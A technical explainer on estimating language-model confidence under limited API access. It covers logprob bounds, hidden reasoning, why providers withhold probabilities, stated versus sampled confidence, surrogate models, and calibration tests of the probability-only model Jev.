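A short list of alternatives is often enough for a multiple-choice question. In an invented example, the API returns the 20 most likely first tokens for the Canberra question, and their probabilities add up to 0.97. B (Canberra) has 0.70, A (Sydney) has 0.15 and C (Melbourne) has 0.05, while D (Perth) isn't on the list. The least likely token on the list has 0.001.

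An unlisted token can't have more than the missing probability, and it can't be likelier than the last token on the list. If r is the missing probability and p_k is the smallest listed one, the probability of an unlisted token u has this limit:

$$p_u \le \min(p_k,\; r)$$

D's probability can't exceed 0.001, so Canberra's renormalized confidence is 0.78 to two decimals. If we knew only that 0.03 of the probability was missing, D could be as high as 0.03, and the confidence could be anywhere from 0.75 (0.70/0.93) to 0.78 (0.70/0.90). If the list omits more than one form of a letter, such as "D" with and without a leading space, the 0.001 limit applies to each missing form separately.

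With only the chosen token's logprob, the range is much wider. If B has 0.70, the other letters could share all of the remaining 0.30 or none of it, so the renormalized confidence could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1. If the reply starts with "Sure", the logprob of that token doesn't show how probable each letter was.

Entropy is harder to recover because it depends on how the missing probability is spread over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a list of k, the unlisted tokens contribute an amount of entropy between these limits:

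$$r\ln\frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; H_{\text{unlisted}} \;\le\; r\ln\frac{V-k}{r}$$

The lower limit corresponds to 30 unlisted tokens with probability 0.001 each, and the upper limit to an even spread over the remaining vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the missing 3% adds between 0.21 and 0.45 nats. That uncertainty is large compared with the entropy of a confident answer, which may be below 0.1 nats. When the listed tokens add up to 0.9999, the missing probability hardly matters.

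Some uncertainty scores avoid the problem by using only the most likely tokens. DeepConf averages over the k most likely tokens, so it works if the provider returns at least k. The first-token score by Chen and colleagues uses the top 50, so computing it from a list of 20 would give a different score that needs its own threshold.

The table shows which of the signals survive at each level of access, assuming that the model doesn't reason out of sight.

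| Signal | Weights | Chosen token and 20 alternatives | Chosen token only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | Yes | Yes, usually almost exact | A range | No |
| Answer-token confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequence average | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full entropy | Yes | A range | No | No |
| P(True) | Yes | Yes | A range | No |
| P(IK) or a correctness head | Yes | No | No | No |
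| Dropout variation | Yes | No | No | No |

P(True) remains usable when an API returns only the most likely tokens, because the two tokens it depends on should both be near the top of the list. Suppose the model outputs "True" with a probability of 0.72. "False" can then have at most 0.28, so P(True) is at least 0.72 even if the API returns nothing else. The second request can also go to a different model that returns logprobs, but the score then measures that model's confidence in the answer.

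No list of alternatives provides the probability of an answer the model didn't write. These APIs return logprobs only for output tokens, so a developer can't score a fixed answer after several different prompts, the way Kim and Kang did with open models.

Partial access also limits recalibration. It rules out temperature scaling for free-form answers, but Platt scaling and isotonic regression work at any level of access that provides a score.

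### Hidden reasoning

The sequence average requires the probability of every token the model wrote, but providers of commercial reasoning models hide most of those tokens. In a sample reply in OpenAI's guide to GPT-5's developer controls, the reasoning entry contains no text. Anthropic's compatibility layer doesn't return Claude's reasoning either, although Claude 5 models reason by default. Anthropic's native API can return a summary of the reasoning, but the summary consists of different tokens, so logprobs for it wouldn't give the average for the original.

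Suppose a model reasons for 600 hidden tokens and then writes a visible answer of 20 tokens with an average logprob of −0.02 (invented numbers). The geometric mean of the visible tokens' probabilities is 0.98. For the whole response, it is 0.95 if the hidden tokens average −0.05, and 0.75 if they average −0.30. The visible tokens make up only about 3% of the response, so a user can't tell from their logprobs which of these is true.

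The visible probabilities are also less useful after a model has reasoned, because the probabilities of its answer tokens then tend to be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. A provider that returned logprobs only for the final answer would give developers the ones least informative about correctness.

Some OpenAI models return logprobs only when reasoning is switched off, and answers written without reasoning are often worse.

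### Why providers withhold probabilities

Providers give little explanation for withholding logprobs. OpenAI's error message tells users that reasoning models don't support them, but not why. Google also gives no reason in its forum reply about the Gemini 3 series.

*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* (LossFunctionary) is a thread about Google's newer API. A reply there, apparently also from staff, says Google "streamlined" the API by removing candidates, so that developers get the model's single best answer. That explains why the API returns one answer instead of several, but not why it lacks logprobs, since a single answer has token probabilities too.

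Outside observers usually say that providers withhold probabilities to make their models harder to copy through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the text of its reply shows only that it answered "Canberra", while the probabilities also show that it gave Sydney a much higher probability than Perth. A copy can therefore learn more from each reply if it is trained on the probabilities too.

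Withholding the probabilities makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a model can be distilled from text alone. The Llama and Qwen reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A provider worried about distillation therefore gains more protection from hiding the reasoning than from hiding the probabilities. GPT-5.1 returns logprobs when there is no reasoning to protect, which is consistent with OpenAI having this concern, but that motive is inferred from how the API behaves.

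The other likely reason is that logits carry information about the network that produced them. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the outputs of commercial APIs could reveal the width of a model's hidden state and, for some smaller models, essentially the whole last layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. This risk is a good reason not to return precise scores for the whole vocabulary, but a weaker reason to withhold a rounded probability for the chosen token.

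Providers may also withhold probabilities for technical reasons. Structured output works by blocking tokens that would break the format, so the provider must decide whether to report probabilities from before or after the blocking. One forum user suspects that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation just to produce logprobs that hide special tokens, and dropped it as not worth keeping. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

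### What users and auditors lose

Google itself has given many of the reasons for disclosing probabilities. In a Google post, Dong suggested accepting a classification automatically only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, and sending it to a person if the probabilities of the top two labels are too close. In the post's example, the label "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.02 and "Positive" has −4.82, which makes "Neutral" about 120 times as likely. Dong also used the average logprob of an answer to check whether retrieved documents supported it.

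People built systems on such advice. The user who started *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had been using logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents, and had to remove them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users report that Google removed the feature from the 2.5 series without an announcement, so a system that used logprobs to decide when to ask a person would have lost that check.

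Token probabilities were never a complete safeguard, as an example in OpenAI's own guide shows. OpenAI gave a model an article about Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article had enough information to answer certain questions. The article only partly covered two of them, and the model judged it sufficient for one and insufficient for the other, each with a probability above 99%. OpenAI notes in the guide that confidence measures certainty in the classification, not whether it is correct, and tells developers to test their thresholds on their own task.

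How much users lose when a provider hides token probabilities depends on the task. For reasoning models, agreement among repeated samples predicts correctness much better than answer-token probabilities do, so users who can pay for the samples lose little accuracy without those probabilities. Users lose more on short answers without reasoning, where token probabilities give a usable confidence score from one request at almost no extra cost, and the model's stated confidence can be a worse substitute.

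If a developer neither publishes calibration measurements nor returns the probabilities, outside auditors can't check whether post-training has made a model's probabilities overconfident. OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, but outsiders probably can't make the same plots for GPT-6 Astra.

### Limited access and provider-computed scores

Providers have options between full disclosure and text alone. A provider could round the probabilities, return them for only a few alternative tokens, or limit the number of requests. It could also give full access to vetted auditors under contract, which would allow independent calibration tests without helping competitors copy the model.

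A provider could also compute the score itself and return one number. Google Cloud's API reference already defines a field like this, the average logprob of the tokens in a reply, and describes a higher value as suggesting a "more confident and coherent response". A provider could include hidden reasoning in the average without showing any of it.

An average is a poor choice for that one number, though, because routine words can keep it high even when the model is unsure of the answer. A developer who receives only the average can't check the probability of the token that determines the answer.

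A correctness head would be more useful, but only the provider can run one on a closed model. A linear head takes almost no compute to run, and the one Xi and colleagues trained was better calibrated than stated confidence, even on new sets of factual questions. Returning its score would reveal little about the network, because a score from 0.00 to 1.00 has 101 possible values and so carries less than seven bits of information per reply.

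Users could test such a score on their own graded questions and fit a correction if it was too high or too low. The provider would have to say which model and which version of the head produced each score, because a silent update could invalidate every threshold and correction fitted to the old scores. It should also publish both AUROC and ECE, since a constant score can have a low ECE.

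## Estimating confidence without the probabilities

A developer who gets only text from a closed model can still estimate its confidence. They can ask the question many times, ask the model how sure it is, use an open model's probabilities, or ask a model whose maker sells probabilities as the product.

### Repeated sampling

If a developer asks the same question n times, the share of replies that give an answer estimates the probability p that the model gives it. The standard error of this share is

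$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an answer's true probability is 0.8 and we estimate it from 20 sampled replies, the standard error is 0.09, so the estimate will usually fall between about 0.6 and 1. With 100 replies, the standard error falls to 0.04. A small sample can also miss unlikely answers. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 replies.

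Unlike the probability of an answer token, the share of n sampled replies that give the same answer averages over different lines of reasoning, and over wordings if the developer groups replies by meaning. Generating n replies takes n times the computation of generating one.

The share of samples that give an answer depends on the sampling settings. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05 (invented numbers). At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra comes up in 96% of samples. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a limit. At a limit of 0.7, it would keep only Canberra, so every sample would give that answer. If the provider fixes these settings, the developer can't recover the original 0.80 by counting samples.

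More samples don't help with errors that the samples share, either. Zollo and colleagues separate the two problems with an inequality:

$$\left|E[Z \mid C] - C\right| \le \left|E[S \mid C] - C\right| + \left|E[Z - S \mid C]\right|$$

Here C is the confidence score, Z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and S is the probability that a new reply would agree with that answer. More samples reduce the first term on the right, which is the error in estimating agreement, but not the second, which is the difference between agreement and accuracy.

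Zollo and colleagues also found a way to avoid sampling repeatedly for every new question. They collect two replies to each of several hundred ungraded questions and record whether the two agree. Because one comparison gives little information about a single question, they average over questions with similar scores. In a hypothetical case where 200 replies have a raw score near 0.95 and the second reply agrees with 150 of them, a score of 0.95 should become 0.75. Isotonic regression fits this correction over the whole range of scores, after which each new question needs only one reply.

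The raw score can be an average token probability. A variant for closed models passes the question and the reply through the open model Gemma-3-4B, then trains a small classifier on Gemma's internal representation to predict whether a second reply will agree with the first. This variant needs neither logprobs nor graded answers. Changing the temperature of the second reply between 0.5 and 0.9 did not significantly change the results, so the exact setting may matter less for reasoning models than the one-token example suggests.

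### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence takes only a few extra tokens. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, the best-known case for it, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They compared stated confidence with the model's probability of its answer. That probability wasn't available for the closed models, so they estimated it by drawing ten replies per question, having GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judge which ones meant the same thing, and taking the share of the most common answer.

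Each cell lists three ECE values in order: for that share, for the confidence the model stated with a single guess, and for the highest confidence it stated when it had to give four guesses with a probability for each.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
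| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence often halved the ECE. Much of that reduction came from asking the model for several guesses. The ECE fell by at least half in only 3 of the 15 combinations with one guess, all on TriviaQA, and in 8 with four guesses. Naming alternatives may make the model consider them when it states its confidence in its first choice.

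Doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 didn't meaningfully improve its calibration, so noise isn't the main explanation for the high ECEs. The sampling settings are a bigger concern, because Tian and colleagues used each provider's defaults, which for Claude meant top-p sampling with a limit of 0.7. This removes unlikely answers and pushes the shares toward 1, so Claude's underlying probabilities may have been better calibrated than the table suggests. Still, the sampled shares for Claude 1 ranked its answers better than its stated confidence did on all three datasets.

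Later studies are less favorable to stated confidence, partly because they could read real token probabilities from open models. On identical answers from five open models, Kim and Kang measured an average ECE of 0.433 for stated confidence and 0.308 for token probabilities read after the prompt that had produced the answer, although which signal was better depended on the prompt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum number more than 90% of the time when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, and that the entropy of the logits separates right from wrong answers much better than that number does.

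Some of these comparisons give token confidence an advantage. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence that had already been temperature-scaled. Isotonic regression on graded answers lowered the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032.

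A model's stated confidence can rank its answers reasonably well even when the numbers are badly off. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 forecasts from the model EF-8B. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A probe on the model's hidden states had less than half the ECE (0.044 compared with 0.093) but almost the same AUROC, about 0.76. Someone without access to the hidden states could have got much of the probe's benefit by correcting the stated numbers. But this depends on the questions, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on forecasts drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage.

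Combining stated confidence with sampling doesn't necessarily make it well calibrated. Wang and colleagues sampled replies from a reasoning model and averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. Without their proposed calibration training, the ECE was 0.176 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.305 on new ones.

### Borrowing an open model's probabilities

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took answers from a closed model and confidence scores from an open surrogate model. They gave both models the same multiple-choice questions, up to 250 from each of 12 datasets. The confidence score was the probability that the surrogate, Llama 2 70B, gave to its own answer. They did not show Llama the closed model's answer.

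They also tried a weighted average of the two signals:

$$c = (1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\,c_{\text{surrogate}}$$

The average AUROCs were:

| Source of the answer | Stated confidence | Surrogate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The surrogate's advantage almost disappears for GPT-4, the strongest of the three. The weighted average still helps, mainly by breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values. With α at 0.001, Llama's probability affected only the order of answers with the same stated confidence, and GPT-4's AUROC was already 0.692. Sampling GPT-4 five times and combining its stated confidences did better (0.719), and adding the surrogate raised this to 0.741.

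A surrogate works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. GPT-4's correctness on each question had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with that of the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also a weaker surrogate.

The method fails when both models share a misconception, because the surrogate is then confident about the same wrong answer. This may be why the surrogate did badly on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's AUROC fell from 0.665 with its stated confidence to below 0.55 with the surrogate's. The method also can't detect a mistake that only the closed model makes. If Llama answers Canberra with a confidence of 0.95 and GPT-4 answers Sydney, Sydney gets a score of 0.95. Asking the surrogate whether Sydney is correct would catch this case, but a weaker surrogate would then also reject correct answers that it hasn't learned.

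The score can also rank answers well and still be miscalibrated. Llama 2 70B was right on 58.8% of the questions and GPT-4 on 73.5%, so even if Llama's confidence matched its own accuracy, it would be about 0.15 too low on average as an estimate of GPT-4's accuracy.

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment with current closed models. The trend in the table suggests that a surrogate needs to be close in ability to the model it stands in for, and the best open models are now only months behind the closed ones. The method requires only one extra run of the open model per question.

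### Jev: probabilities as a product

In September 2026, the startup TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities and no text. The user sends a passage and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three question types: Choice picks from a list, Score places the passage on a scale, and Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Given the four cities, Jev might return 0.83 for Canberra, 0.11 for Sydney, 0.04 for Melbourne and 0.02 for Perth (invented numbers).

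A Choice answer also includes a "confidence", which is not the probability of being right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the formula, where k is the number of options and p_max is the highest probability:

$$c = \frac{k\,p_{\max} - 1}{k - 1}$$

For the Canberra answer it is 0.77, although the probability is 0.83. Calibration tests should use the probability.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes that every answer comes with "calibrated probabilities" and credits a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). The post lists a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, and response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe hasn't published the architecture, the training data or the reward. According to *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*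 (Islam, 2026), the post contains no calibration measurements and uses the predictions of large models from other companies as its reference. Those predictions can be wrong, so matching them doesn't show that an answer is correct.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, infers from 10,000 API calls that Jev is a language-model network that reads the passage once, handles each question in a separate branch, and converts the result directly into probabilities. Hume calls this speculative, and is least sure of the guess that only part of the network is active for each input. TypeSafe says Jev is not an LLM. Zhang (2026), in *What Is RLCD?*, thinks the training method extends reward models, which learn to predict which of two replies people prefer, to longer lists of options. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers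 from the first days after the release and concluded that the evidence can neither confirm nor refute the company's description of the architecture. Testing the calibration claim requires only graded answers.

### Can anyone sell calibrated probabilities?

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that the claim can't hold in general, because calibration depends on the user's data as well as the model. Two companies can define spam the same way and receive different amounts of it, but Jev gives both the same probability for the same email.

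Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that spam is equally likely to get a given score at both companies, and so is legitimate mail. If π is the share of email that is spam and p is the fraction of emails with that score that are spam, then

$$\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} = \frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\cdot\frac{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}{\pi_A/(1-\pi_A)}$$

In an invented example, half of company A's email is spam, and a spam score of 0.7 is calibrated there because 70% of the emails with that score are spam. At company B, where 10% of the email is spam, only 21% of the emails with that score are spam.

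The argument is sound, but it applies to every model used on new data, including models whose token probabilities are available. It rules out a guarantee for all users but does not show how large the error will be for any particular user. A user can also reduce the problem by stating the base rate in the passage, if the model uses it.

Different data can't explain all of Jev's errors. Islam describes a test, posted on GitHub, in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. The correct probability, one in six, follows from the question itself.

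### Outside tests of Jev

Several groups have since tested Jev on more ordinary tasks. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), political scientists at Leiden University, repeated seven published studies with it. Islam tested it for the software firm Verne. The table also includes the work of Rafe and Das, as reported by Islam and by Tang and Zheng, and the work of Deußer and colleagues, as summarized by Brom and Weigang.

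| Testers | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Deußer and colleagues | 37 datasets | Well calibrated, and useful for deciding which answers to accept |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | 8 tasks from 7 political science studies | Better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all 8, but not consistently better than Qwen3.8-27B's |
| Islam | 1,232 messages to a bank, 77 categories | Overconfident: 79.5% right, with an average confidence of 88.1% (ECE 0.086) |
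| Rafe and Das | 2,416 human judgments of Texas crash reports | Probabilities not extreme enough; average of 4.8% for labels that applied in 2.7% of cases |

Confidence estimates were too high on the bank messages and not extreme enough on the crash reports. On the bank messages, answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. On the crash reports, the best correction multiplied the log-odds by 1.63. Ignoring any constant shift, that would change a probability of 0.90 to 0.97 and one of 0.03 to 0.003.

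*TypedBench* (2026) found that the same model could be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and it recommends a separate correction for each question. It also found that rewording the same rule could change the strongest model's accuracy by 24 points. Opposite errors can cancel when researchers pool their data, so a low average error over many datasets is weak evidence of good calibration on a new one. In the tests of alignment-failure detection that Tang and Zheng review, Jev had an ECE of 0.047 on the pooled benchmarks but a median ECE of 0.168 on the individual ones.

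Correcting the scale of the probabilities takes few labels. In Islam's test, a temperature fitted on 50 graded messages cut the median ECE on new messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and fitting it on 400 barely helped further. But in 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly 0 after rounding to two decimals, and no rescaling can recover those cases.

Whether Jev is worth using depends on the alternative. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns at most five token probabilities per position, and none when the model uses reasoning. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked which of two parties was further to the right, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen's. Jev answered in 0.09 to 0.27 seconds, while Luna took 0.75 to 1.04 seconds. But Luna was cheaper on six of the seven main tasks at OpenAI's batch prices, and sometimes more accurate.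 On tweets from 2023, Luna was right 84.2% of the time and Jev 76.2%.

A developer who can run an open model may not need a special product. Tang and Zheng cite an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The version scored by the ordinary probabilities of its answer labels had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.972 for the version built to return probabilities as Jev does. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.050. Ibrahim and Zaki, whose work Tang and Zheng also review, found that Jev was better calibrated than the stated confidence of most language models they tested, but worse than that of the best three.

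### Turning a score into a promise

Brom and Weigang tested a stricter use of these probabilities, in which software automatically accepts answers whose probability is above a threshold meant to guarantee that 95% of accepted answers are right. The probabilities from Jev and from Laya, an open model of the same kind, ranked answers well, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. But when they set Jev's threshold using English requests to a voice assistant, at least 95% of accepted answers were right in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

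The promise can also fail on data just like the sample used to set the threshold, because a threshold with exactly 95% accuracy in the sample may owe some of that accuracy to luck. With thresholds chosen this way, the promise failed in 147 of 190 evaluations of Jev and Laya. It held in all 190 with Learn then Test, a procedure that accepts a threshold only if the sample provides strong statistical evidence for it.

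To be 95% confident that accuracy above a threshold is at least 95%, a developer needs at least 59 graded answers above a threshold fixed in advance, and more if any of them are wrong. If the true accuracy were only 95%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.
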